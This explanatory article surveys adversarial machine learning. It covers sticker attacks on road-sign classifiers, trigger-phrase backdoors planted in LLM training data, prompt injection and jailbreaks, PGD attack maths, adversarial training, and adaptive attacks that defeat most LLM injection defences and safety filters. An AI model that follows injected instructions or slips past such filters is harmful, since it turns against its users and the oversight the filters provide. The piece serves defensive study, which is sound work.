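# Adversarial robustness, data poisoning defences and resilience to AI-enabled cyberattack in deployed AI systems

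## How can an attacker make an AI system fail?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software by hand, whereas a training algorithm produces a machine-learning model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit the training examples. Nobody can tell what the model will do with a new input just by reading those numbers. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. They can make a model fail by carefully altering an input or planting corrupt material among the training examples, without breaking into a computer.

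*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of two decades of research, traces the study of these attacks to work on spam filters in the mid-2000s, when researchers found that slight changes of wording could get junk mail past a filter. Interest grew sharply after 2014, once researchers had found the same weakness in neural networks that recognise images. The field differs from the study of ordinary error because it assumes an attacker who looks for the worst case, whereas problems such as fog or dirt on a camera lens occur at random.

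Much of the vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It covers both predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

### Training and use

An attacker can make a deployed model fail by altering its input rather than the model itself. An input altered for this purpose is called an adversarial example. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made one from a real stop sign by adding black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti. Their classifier, a model they had built to sort images into 17 kinds of American road sign, got 91% of its test images right. In photographs taken from 15 combinations of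 distance and angle, up to 40 feet away, it labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" every time. In video from a car driving towards the sign, it gave that label to 84.8% of the sampled frames, but without the stickers it recognised the stop sign in every frame.

The pattern on the stickers was calculated. If f(x) is the label that the classifier gives to an image x, and y is the correct label, the attacker in an untargeted attack looks for an altered image x′, close to x, for which f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label y* and needs f(x′) = y*. Eykholt and colleagues searched for a single pattern that would produce their chosen label across many photographs, taken at different distances and in different light, because a pattern tuned to one photograph may stop working as the car moves.

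Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts a model by adding or altering some of its training data. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of text from the public web, and the AI company Anthropic points out that anyone can publish a page that might end up in that text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on models they trained themselves. They planted documents in which ordinary prose broke off at a trigger phrase and turned into gibberish. The models then wrote normally unless a prompt contained the trigger phrase, which made them produce gibberish. As few as 250 planted documents had this effect on every size of model they tested, but it is still unknown whether the same holds for more harmful behaviour.

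A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing can easily miss it because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it. The attacker has to plant the backdoor and later get the trigger into the model's input. The second step need not be hard. In an example from Anthropic, the attacker places the trigger on a website, and the model breaks down when it retrieves the page. Other kinds of poisoning need no trigger. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours on Twitter because users had fed poisoned material to the system, which kept learning from its conversations.

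### Instructions and data in one stream

Language models are vulnerable in use in a way that image classifiers are not, because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page or email they have fetched as a single stream of text, with no separate channel for commands. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

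A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection the attacker is a third party, who hides instructions in material the model reads and so diverts it from the user's task. An assistant that summarises someone's inbox might come across an email containing an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. Here the user is often the victim. (NIST's taxonomy calls this "indirect" prompt injection, because it also applies the term to some of the text that users type themselves.)

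### What a threat model specifies

Judging whether a defence works requires specifying the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker knows, can change and wants, and it has four parts.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the system including its parameters, to "black-box", where they know little or nothing, with "grey-box" in between. They may have access to the training data, the parameters, the documents a model retrieves, or only the field where users type. Their goal may be to stop other people using the system (which NIST calls an availability breakdown), to make it produce the output they want (an integrity violation), or to extract private data or the model's parameters (a privacy compromise). For generative AI, NIST's taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting round restrictions the system's owner has placed on it.

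The budget limits how much the attacker may change. For images, researchers usually write it as ε, the largest change to an input that the threat model allows:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it caps the overall change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In poisoning, the budget is a number of documents or a share of the training data.

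| | Altered road sign | Planted web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Full, including the classifier's parameters | None of the finished model, which does not exist yet |
| Access | The surface of the sign, but not the camera or the car | Some of the training text, and later a prompt or a page that the model reads |
| Budget | Stickers that could pass for graffiti | A fixed number of documents |
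| Goal | The label "Speed Limit 45" | Gibberish after the trigger, normal behaviour otherwise |

### How the verdict changes with the attacker

An attack's success rate depends on whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label or any wrong label. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped their photographs by hand, so that the sign always sat in the frame as the attack expected. When they cropped at random instead, the stickers became less reliable. On a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, the attack produced the chosen wrong label 60% of the time, down from 80% in the earlier lab test. A vendor could truthfully report that drop as progress from random cropping, but the same classifier gave some wrong label 100% of the time. On the first classifier, the figures were 70% for the chosen label and 90% for any wrong label. The rate for any wrong label matters more to a driver, because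 the car may fail to stop whichever wrong label the classifier gives a stop sign.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters at least as much. The sticker attack was white-box, meaning the attackers knew the classifier's internals, because they had built it themselves. Car makers do not publish their models, so in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) designed attacks on publicly available models and tested whether they carried over to four commercial car models. The attacks were meant to stop the cars from detecting a stop sign or speed-limit sign. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. In the other two combinations the attack worked every time, so the result does not show that cars are safe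 in general.

Lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. This makes signs harder to hide, because an attack must succeed at every moment when the system might detect the sign, and easier to fake, because one success is enough. Suppose, as a simplification, that there are ten such moments and that an attack succeeds at each with an independent probability of 0.9. It hides the sign with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while an attack of the same strength that fakes a sign is almost certain to succeed. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% on the older measure to 6.6% or less, even with full knowledge of the model.

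Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's access to the system and how they can alter its input. A cap on the number of queries hinders an attacker who has to probe the system repeatedly, but not one who prepares the attack on a different model and submits it once. A classifier that withstands faint changes spread across a whole image may still fail against stickers, which change a small area a great deal.

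Researchers often assume a stronger attacker than those seen in practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. The investigators identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. White-box tests, which assume the attacker knows the system's design, are still worth running because they show how bad things could get and a secret design may not stay secret, but they are a poor guide to how often attacks happen.

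### Tested and proved robustness

Evidence that a defence works comes in two kinds. The commoner kind is a test: researchers attack the system and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. The other is a certificate, a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given output. For a classifier and an input x, it establishes that

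f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

One successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but a series of unsuccessful ones may mean either that the defence is strong or that the attackers did not try hard enough. The evidence for most defences in use is of this second kind. A serious test therefore uses an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. This is especially important for models in use, because the attacker can study the defence before choosing an input. In a poisoning attack, however, the attacker has to commit to the planted documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model, which Anthropic considers a modest advantage for the defender.

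Tests give an upper bound on a classifier's accuracy under the best possible attack within a given budget, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a classifier still labels 70 of 100 test images correctly after the strongest attack anyone has tried on it, and certificates cover 45 of those 70. Its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and covered by a certificate at that budget, is 45%. Under the best possible attack, it would label between 45 and 70 images correctly. Better attacks can lower the upper bound, and better proofs can raise the lower one. Both bounds apply only to that budget, and a certificate for small pixel changes gives no guarantee against stickers.

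"Certify" also has a legal sense. A regulator or an accredited body may certify a product after checking it against a standard, which is called conformity assessment. Tekeste and colleagues place such governance at the level of the organisation. It can require developers to validate robustness and document that they did, but by itself it gives no direct technical assurance. A product may therefore have legal certification without a mathematical proof of robustness, or the reverse.

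### AI as the attacker's tool

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, the attacker uses AI, for example, to help find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or carry out parts of a break-in. The target can be any computer network, such as a hospital's, and need not run any AI. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on computer systems to older cybersecurity taxonomies, even when those systems host AI.

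Breaking into a network that runs AI can help an attacker make the AI fail. An intruder who copies a model's parameters gains white-box knowledge for later attacks on that model, and one who gains access to the training data can poison it.

Attackers can also target the safeguards meant to keep them from using AI. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters on inputs and outputs. Jailbreaks attack the refusals. The filters are often language models themselves, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that hostile inputs can defeat them too, sometimes the same inputs that defeat the model they guard. The more these failures overlap, the less protection the filter adds. If the model and its filter each let through one hostile request in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when they fail on the same requests.

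Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can leave out the filter and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot prevent this after release. Defence then depends on the resilience of the networks under attack, meaning their ability to prevent, detect, limit and recover from an intrusion.

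## Why do tiny changes to an input fool a model, and how far does training against them help?

A change too faint for a person to notice can still alter a model's answer, because it adjusts thousands of input values at once and every adjustment pushes the answer the same way. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results:

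s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Say the model answers "cat" when the score s(x) is above zero and "dog" otherwise. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε, and who wants the model to take a cat for a dog, lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε. The score then falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

and no other change within the budget lowers it further.

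A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. In this example, the values run from 0 to 1 and the model's weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01. Each value can change by up to ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changing one value by ε moves the score by about 0.0003 on average. Changing all of them in the directions that lower the score reduces it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. In a logistic model, which turns the score into a probability, that lowers the probability of "cat" from 70% to 47%.

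Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less, because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each value goes up or down by ε at random, the score typically moves by ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is 55 times less than under the attack. A model can therefore handle grainy pictures well and still fail on an attacked picture that looks no worse.

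### Why deep networks behave this way

Deep networks are not linear, and researchers still disagree about why they share this weakness. Tekeste and colleagues trace one explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued soon after the discovery of adversarial examples that networks are fragile because they behave almost linearly. Close to an image, a network's output changes roughly in proportion to the change in each input value. These rates of change, which make up the gradient, take the place of the weights in the sum above. This explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces gradients large enough for the total to matter. The linear description is also only approximate, since attacks that take many small steps usually do better than those that take one large step.

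Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that tiny changes fool a model because it relies on faint patterns in the data. People ignore these patterns, but they help predict an image's label, so a network trained only for accuracy will use them, even though a small change can reverse them. To test this explanation, the researchers altered training images slightly so that an existing model mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, and labelled each altered image with the wrong answer. They then trained a new model on these images alone. The training set looked mislabelled to a person, yet the new model classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have carried information that holds for real cats and dogs.

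Another explanation is that adversarial examples follow from ordinary error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that a model which sometimes fails on noisy images must also fail on images very close to the original. This happens because images have so many input values. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of an image's 3,072 values typically moves it about 5.5 in the ℓ2 norm. If a linear model gets 1% of these noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is only about 0.23 from the original. An attacker can change the image in exactly the direction of that error, which random noise almost never does.

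These explanations are compatible, because the last one does not specify which patterns a network relies on, and the experiment with mislabelled images does not show that fragile patterns account for every adversarial example. But they imply different remedies. If ordinary error is the cause, better accuracy under noise should also help against attackers, whereas fragile patterns will remain a problem as long as training rewards a model for using them.

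### Searching for the worst change

An attacker who knows a model's parameters, written θ, can treat the attack as a maximisation problem. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Developers use gradients to find out how to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the image, which shows how to adjust each pixel value so that the loss rises. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the standard step as

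xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

At each step, every value moves by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and clipping keeps it within ε of its original value. The benchmark's white-box attacks took 20 steps with α set to 0.15ε. On the 0–255 scale with ε = 8, a value that was originally 120 can move 1.2 per step but must stay between 112 and 128. The 20 steps add up to 3ε, so a value can move towards one limit, reverse when the gradient changes sign, and still reach the other. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent (PGD) and usually start it from a random point within ε of the original input.

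The search can miss the worst change, so the measured accuracy depends on how good the search is. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 50 small photographs and a model trained to resist attack. The model labelled 92% correctly before any attack, 58% after a simple PGD attack, and 52% after a quick version of a stronger set of attacks.

### One step of adversarial training

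Adversarial training means training a model on the worst inputs an attack can find within the budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with stating it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, training alternates between the two, and one step goes as follows.

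1. The training program takes a batch of labelled images, often about a thousand, and moves each to a random point within its budget.
2. With the parameters held fixed, it runs several PGD steps on every image, clipping after each.
3. It computes the loss on the altered images, using the original, correct labels.
4. It adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that loss, discards the altered images and takes the next batch.

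The attack has to start again after each update to the model because an input change that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

For a linear model, the sum at the start of this section gives the exact worst case, so no search is needed. If y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, the attacker reduces the margin y·s(x) to y·s(x) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Training on that smaller margin penalises each unit of weight by ε. A pixel value that separates cats from dogs by less than the attacker can move it no longer helps, so its weight shrinks towards zero. Deep networks have no such formula, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so adversarial training on its own provides no certificate of robustness.

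### Where robust accuracy stands

Researchers report two figures for a model trained this way. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. The main public record of these figures is the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The RobustBench tests that matter most here use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has much larger photographs in a thousand categories.

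| Test and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Standard training | 94.78% | 0% |
| | Madry and colleagues' method, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | First place on the leaderboard, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | Vision transformer, 2025 (not on the leaderboard) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Standard training, ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |
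| | Adversarial training, ResNet-50, 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| | First place on the leaderboard, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Standard training leaves models with no resistance, and adversarial training clearly works within its perturbation budget. Most of the rise in robustness on CIFAR-10 came between 2018 and 2024. The top model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, dates from 2024, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July 2026 that no model on the leaderboard was newer than 2024. The ImageNet table is of similar age, since the project's files last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

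The best published results are therefore now higher than first place on the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported the 74.97% in the table, using a vision transformer, a network design that cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0%, more than 11 points above the leaderboard's first place, with a model of about a billion parameters trained on about a billion images.

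A difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy under attack means little, since a further attack can erase it. The MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on CIFAR-10, but an attack tailored to its design cut the score to 73.10%. Wu and colleagues' result comes from AutoAttack alone.

The size of the budget also affects how good a result looks, so a buyer can learn very little from a robust accuracy quoted without its norm and ε. Wu and colleagues reached 86.06% under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the other common test on CIFAR-10. In the linear example, with all weights equal in size, that budget can move the score by only 0.28, compared with 0.96 for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

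### Comparing robust models with people

Even the best of these models gets about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images wrong under attack. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robustness would level off at about 90%, based on how it had grown with computing power. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because a change of 8/255 to such small pictures sometimes makes the original object unclear.

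Even if robust models and people had similar limits, they might not see alike. There is some reason to expect a resemblance, because a model that cannot rely on fragile patterns has to use sturdier ones, and several studies have found that images designed to steer robust networks also steer human judgement. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the two differ. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures. For each picture, two of the classifiers favoured different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

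The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time, while each classifier's choice matched it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average over the four classifiers was bound to be near 50%, because participants had to choose between the labels of two classifiers that always disagreed. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to make classifiers disagree, so the gap does not predict everyday error rates, but it shows that a model can resist small changes and still categorise images differently from people.

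### What the training costs

The loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on which models are compared. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's top-ranked model is only 1.1 points below the leaderboard's standard model, but it is also a much larger network trained on far more data. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where both models have the same design, the table shows a loss of 12.5 points.

Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with standard models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget to 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a version of the test with a hundred categories. About half of the matches were approximate, because nobody had published a standard result for the exact design. With only the exact matches, the range was 4 to 14 points. Compared with the best standard model of any design,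 the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models lost 5.85 points on average. Their average error rate was 6.35%, nearly 13 times the standard model's 0.5%.

Part of this loss may be unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues (2019), which found the trade-off to be inherent, and a simplified case shows how that can happen. In this case, one feature of an image points to the right label 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to alter. Another 3,072 features are almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but each leans towards the right label by 0.04. A model that averages these weak features is right about 98.7% of the time. An attacker who moves each of them by 0.08 reverses the lean, and accuracy falls to 1.3%. A model that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% under attack, but its clean accuracy is 3.7 points lower than the averaging model's.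 It is not known how closely real images resemble this case, and Wu and colleagues' 95.76% suggests that more data and larger models can recover much of the loss on a simple test.

Adversarial training needs a lot of data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the model in first place used another 300 million made by an image generator. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of generated images on a smaller vision transformer. Trained only on the real images, it reached 56.85% robust and 77.16% clean accuracy. With nine generated images for every real one, the figures rose to 73.77% and 94.40%. (They measured robustness with a PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.) Few organisations that deploy a specialised classifier, such as one for rare diseases or machinery faults, have a generator good enough to supply images on that scale.

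Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because every update needs an attack first. Ten PGD steps add ten forward and backward passes through the network, so each training step takes about 11 times as much computation as usual. The ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues tested had been trained with three steps, which takes about four times as much. Longer training also helps, but with diminishing returns. Wu and colleagues' largest model went from 72.17% to 74.97% when they trained it for five times as many rounds.

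Developers can also choose how to balance clean accuracy against robust accuracy. TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty when the model's outputs on the original and altered images differ, weighted by a setting called β. Raising β usually improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. For Wu and colleagues' model, however, raising it from 3 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy, from 71.31% to 70.69%. The right setting depends on the model, so a developer who copies one from an earlier paper may lose clean accuracy without gaining robustness.

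### Changes the training did not cover

Adversarial training helps a model withstand the kinds of changes used in training, but its protection against other changes is uneven. Croce and colleagues tested three robust CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. A standard model labelled 74.4% correctly, while the robust models labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. This is probably because adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad differences in brightness, which fog reduces.

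Fog is a bad case, though. Adversarial training helps on average over the full set of corruptions, which also includes blur and several kinds of noise. One robust model on RobustBench scores 82.82% on that set, compared with 73.46% for the standard model, although the robust model is also larger and had more training data. Size seems to help with other norms too. The billion-parameter ImageNet model was trained against ℓ∞ changes but also beat earlier records for robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes. The ℓ1 budget caps the sum of the individual changes.

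Stickers fall outside all these small budgets. In the linear example, a patch on 5% of the picture covers about 154 values. If the attacker can change each of those by 0.5, the score moves by 154 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.77, which is most of the shift caused by the faint change to the whole picture. A change of 0.5 is 16 times the ℓ∞ budget, so robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't measure resistance to stickers, and a developer who expects them has to train and test against them.

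### Tests on products in use

Laboratory tests usually measure a model alone, whereas a product surrounds it with a camera, other software and sometimes several more models. The car study by Wang and colleagues, in which most attacks had no effect, shows that published success rates can be a poor guide to how well an attack works on a particular product, and to which attack a manufacturer should guard against first. One attack succeeded 89.8% of the time in the paper that introduced it but 0% of the time in the commercial test. Another had a published rate of only 18.9% but worked every time against one of the cars.

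Attack success rates measured in the laboratory are often too high because researchers tune the attack to the model they then test it on. They also count success one image at a time, which ignores a car's memory of signs it has already detected. Robust accuracy on a leaderboard tends to understate robustness in deployment, since it assumes a white-box attacker who can set every pixel value exactly. Someone with a printer and tape can't do that, and sunlight, distance and the camera all distort what they print.

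The same rates can also understate the risk, because an attacker can choose what to attack and how. The low overall success rate in the car study applies to someone who picks a car, a sign and an attack at random. A real attacker could buy or rent the target car model, try several attacks in private and use only one that works. For the car where an attack worked every time, the risk to the driver is close to 100% for that type of sign.

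Robust accuracy is also an average. The top-ranked model on CIFAR-10 scores about 74%, but an attacker who needs only one wrong answer and can try five unrelated images has about a 78% chance of getting one.

Keeping a model's parameters secret makes an attack harder, but an attacker can still search for inputs that fool it. Reznik and colleagues made their pictures without using gradients. Their program generated 22 candidate pictures at a time and used only the probabilities the classifiers returned to pick the best, from which it bred the next set. It ran for up to 500 rounds, or at most 11,000 queries per picture for each classifier. The method would also work on a classifier available only as an online service, provided the service returns probabilities or similar scores. If it returns only the label, this kind of search is slower. The pictures were new images rather than small changes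 to existing ones, so the number of queries is only a rough guide to what an ordinary adversarial example would take.

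## Why do defences fail once the attacker adapts?

A defence can score well in a test without removing any weakness, because an attack also fails when it loses the information that guides its search. The PGD search described above follows the gradient. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels, spaced 17 brightness steps apart, before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel now almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD has no direction to move in and fails on nearly every image.

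Rounding the inputs leaves the weakness in place. In the linear cat-and-dog example, the attacker shifted each of 3,072 values by 8 steps. If the values are spread evenly, rounding cancels that shift for 9 values in every 17 but pushes the other 8 to the next level, 17 steps away. The average shift is still 8/17 × 17, or 8 steps, so the score still falls by about 0.96. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient and recover the direction in which to shift each value.

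Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Besides defences that used operations like rounding, they found some that scrambled the gradient with randomness and others whose long chains of computation made it vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, reducing four of the seven to 0% accuracy. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its later RobustBench score was only about three points lower.

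Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is malfunctioning. A one-step attack should not beat one that takes many steps, nor should an attack without access to the gradient beat one that has it. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search missed. Letting the attack change the input more should raise its success rate, and removing the limit should bring the rate to 100%. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the list does not cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still score well only because its gradient is hidden.

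### Adaptive tests that were too weak

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. In most cases the defended classifier did no better than an undefended one.

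The original testers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how the new defence differed. Some had also told the attack to maximise the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search could end at an image the classifier still got right. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They spent more time on each defence, reading its code and working out which part made existing attacks fail. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

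### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models then went back to weaker tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic search with little computing power. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

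Seven of the twelve defences can be added to any model, so Nasr and colleagues could compare them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does office tasks while reading material that may contain hostile instructions. The fixed attack was a template supplied with the benchmark. In the adaptive attack, another language model wrote a text and revised it based on how the assistant reacted, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

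| Defence | Type | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt wording | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
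| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | Secret check | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who ran only that test could have credited any of the seven defences with a perfect result, or concluded that the model needed no protection. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but the assistant completed about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place.

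The other five defences went through different tests, so their figures cannot be used to rank them. RPO, which adds optimised wording to the prompt, failed against 98% of attacks. Three defences trained the model further on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed every time, and the share of attacks that succeeded against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret the attacker is not supposed to know, was reported to miss almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case. They attribute the failures of the trained models to the use of attacks prepared in advance, whereas adversarial training for image classifiers searches for new attacks at every step.

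Keeping the design of the MELON defence secret gave some protection, but most attacks succeeded without inside knowledge. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt and compares the two runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without being told how MELON works and 95% of the time when given the full design.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attempted 40 challenges and collectively beat them all. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. That comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

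These results do not cover every possible defence. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading untrusted material, because the attack could not work in most of the chosen scenarios. Two tests in 2026 also found defences outside the model that held. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a filter in ordinary program code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attack success against an external control fell from 4.2% to 2.6% when the attack became adaptive. That test was small (n = 3), and the adaptive attack should have been stronger, so the drop may mean that it was poorly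 tuned.

### Why language models are harder to measure

Researchers who test image classifiers can at least agree on what they are measuring. An attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, and the classifier either gives the right label or doesn't. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models lack almost all of this structure.

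There is no agreed limit on what the attacker may do, because any text might produce a harmful answer. A jailbreak can be a short phrase or a long conversation, and the attacker may also retrain an open-weight model. Two teams can therefore both report a 5% attack success rate after testing against attackers of very different strength. The most effective attack is also harder to find in text than in images, because words can't be changed by a small fraction the way pixel values can. One widely used gradient method makes 256,000 queries to find one string of 20 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

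Testers must also decide whether each attack succeeded, and they usually use another language model as the judge. The judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, or the attack may cause it to misjudge the answer. Such errors matter most when attacks rarely work. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of attempts, and the judge correctly flags 90% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. The measured success rate is 0.9% + 2.97%, or about 3.9%, and more than three-quarters of that comes from harmless answers wrongly flagged. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence uses the judge as its own filter. That defence would get a perfect score by definition, however many harmful answers the judge missed.

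Products also change, because companies update their models and filters without announcing it, often to block an attack that someone has just published. A researcher who repeats the test a month later may be testing a different system, and can't tell whether the defence improved in general or only against one attack.

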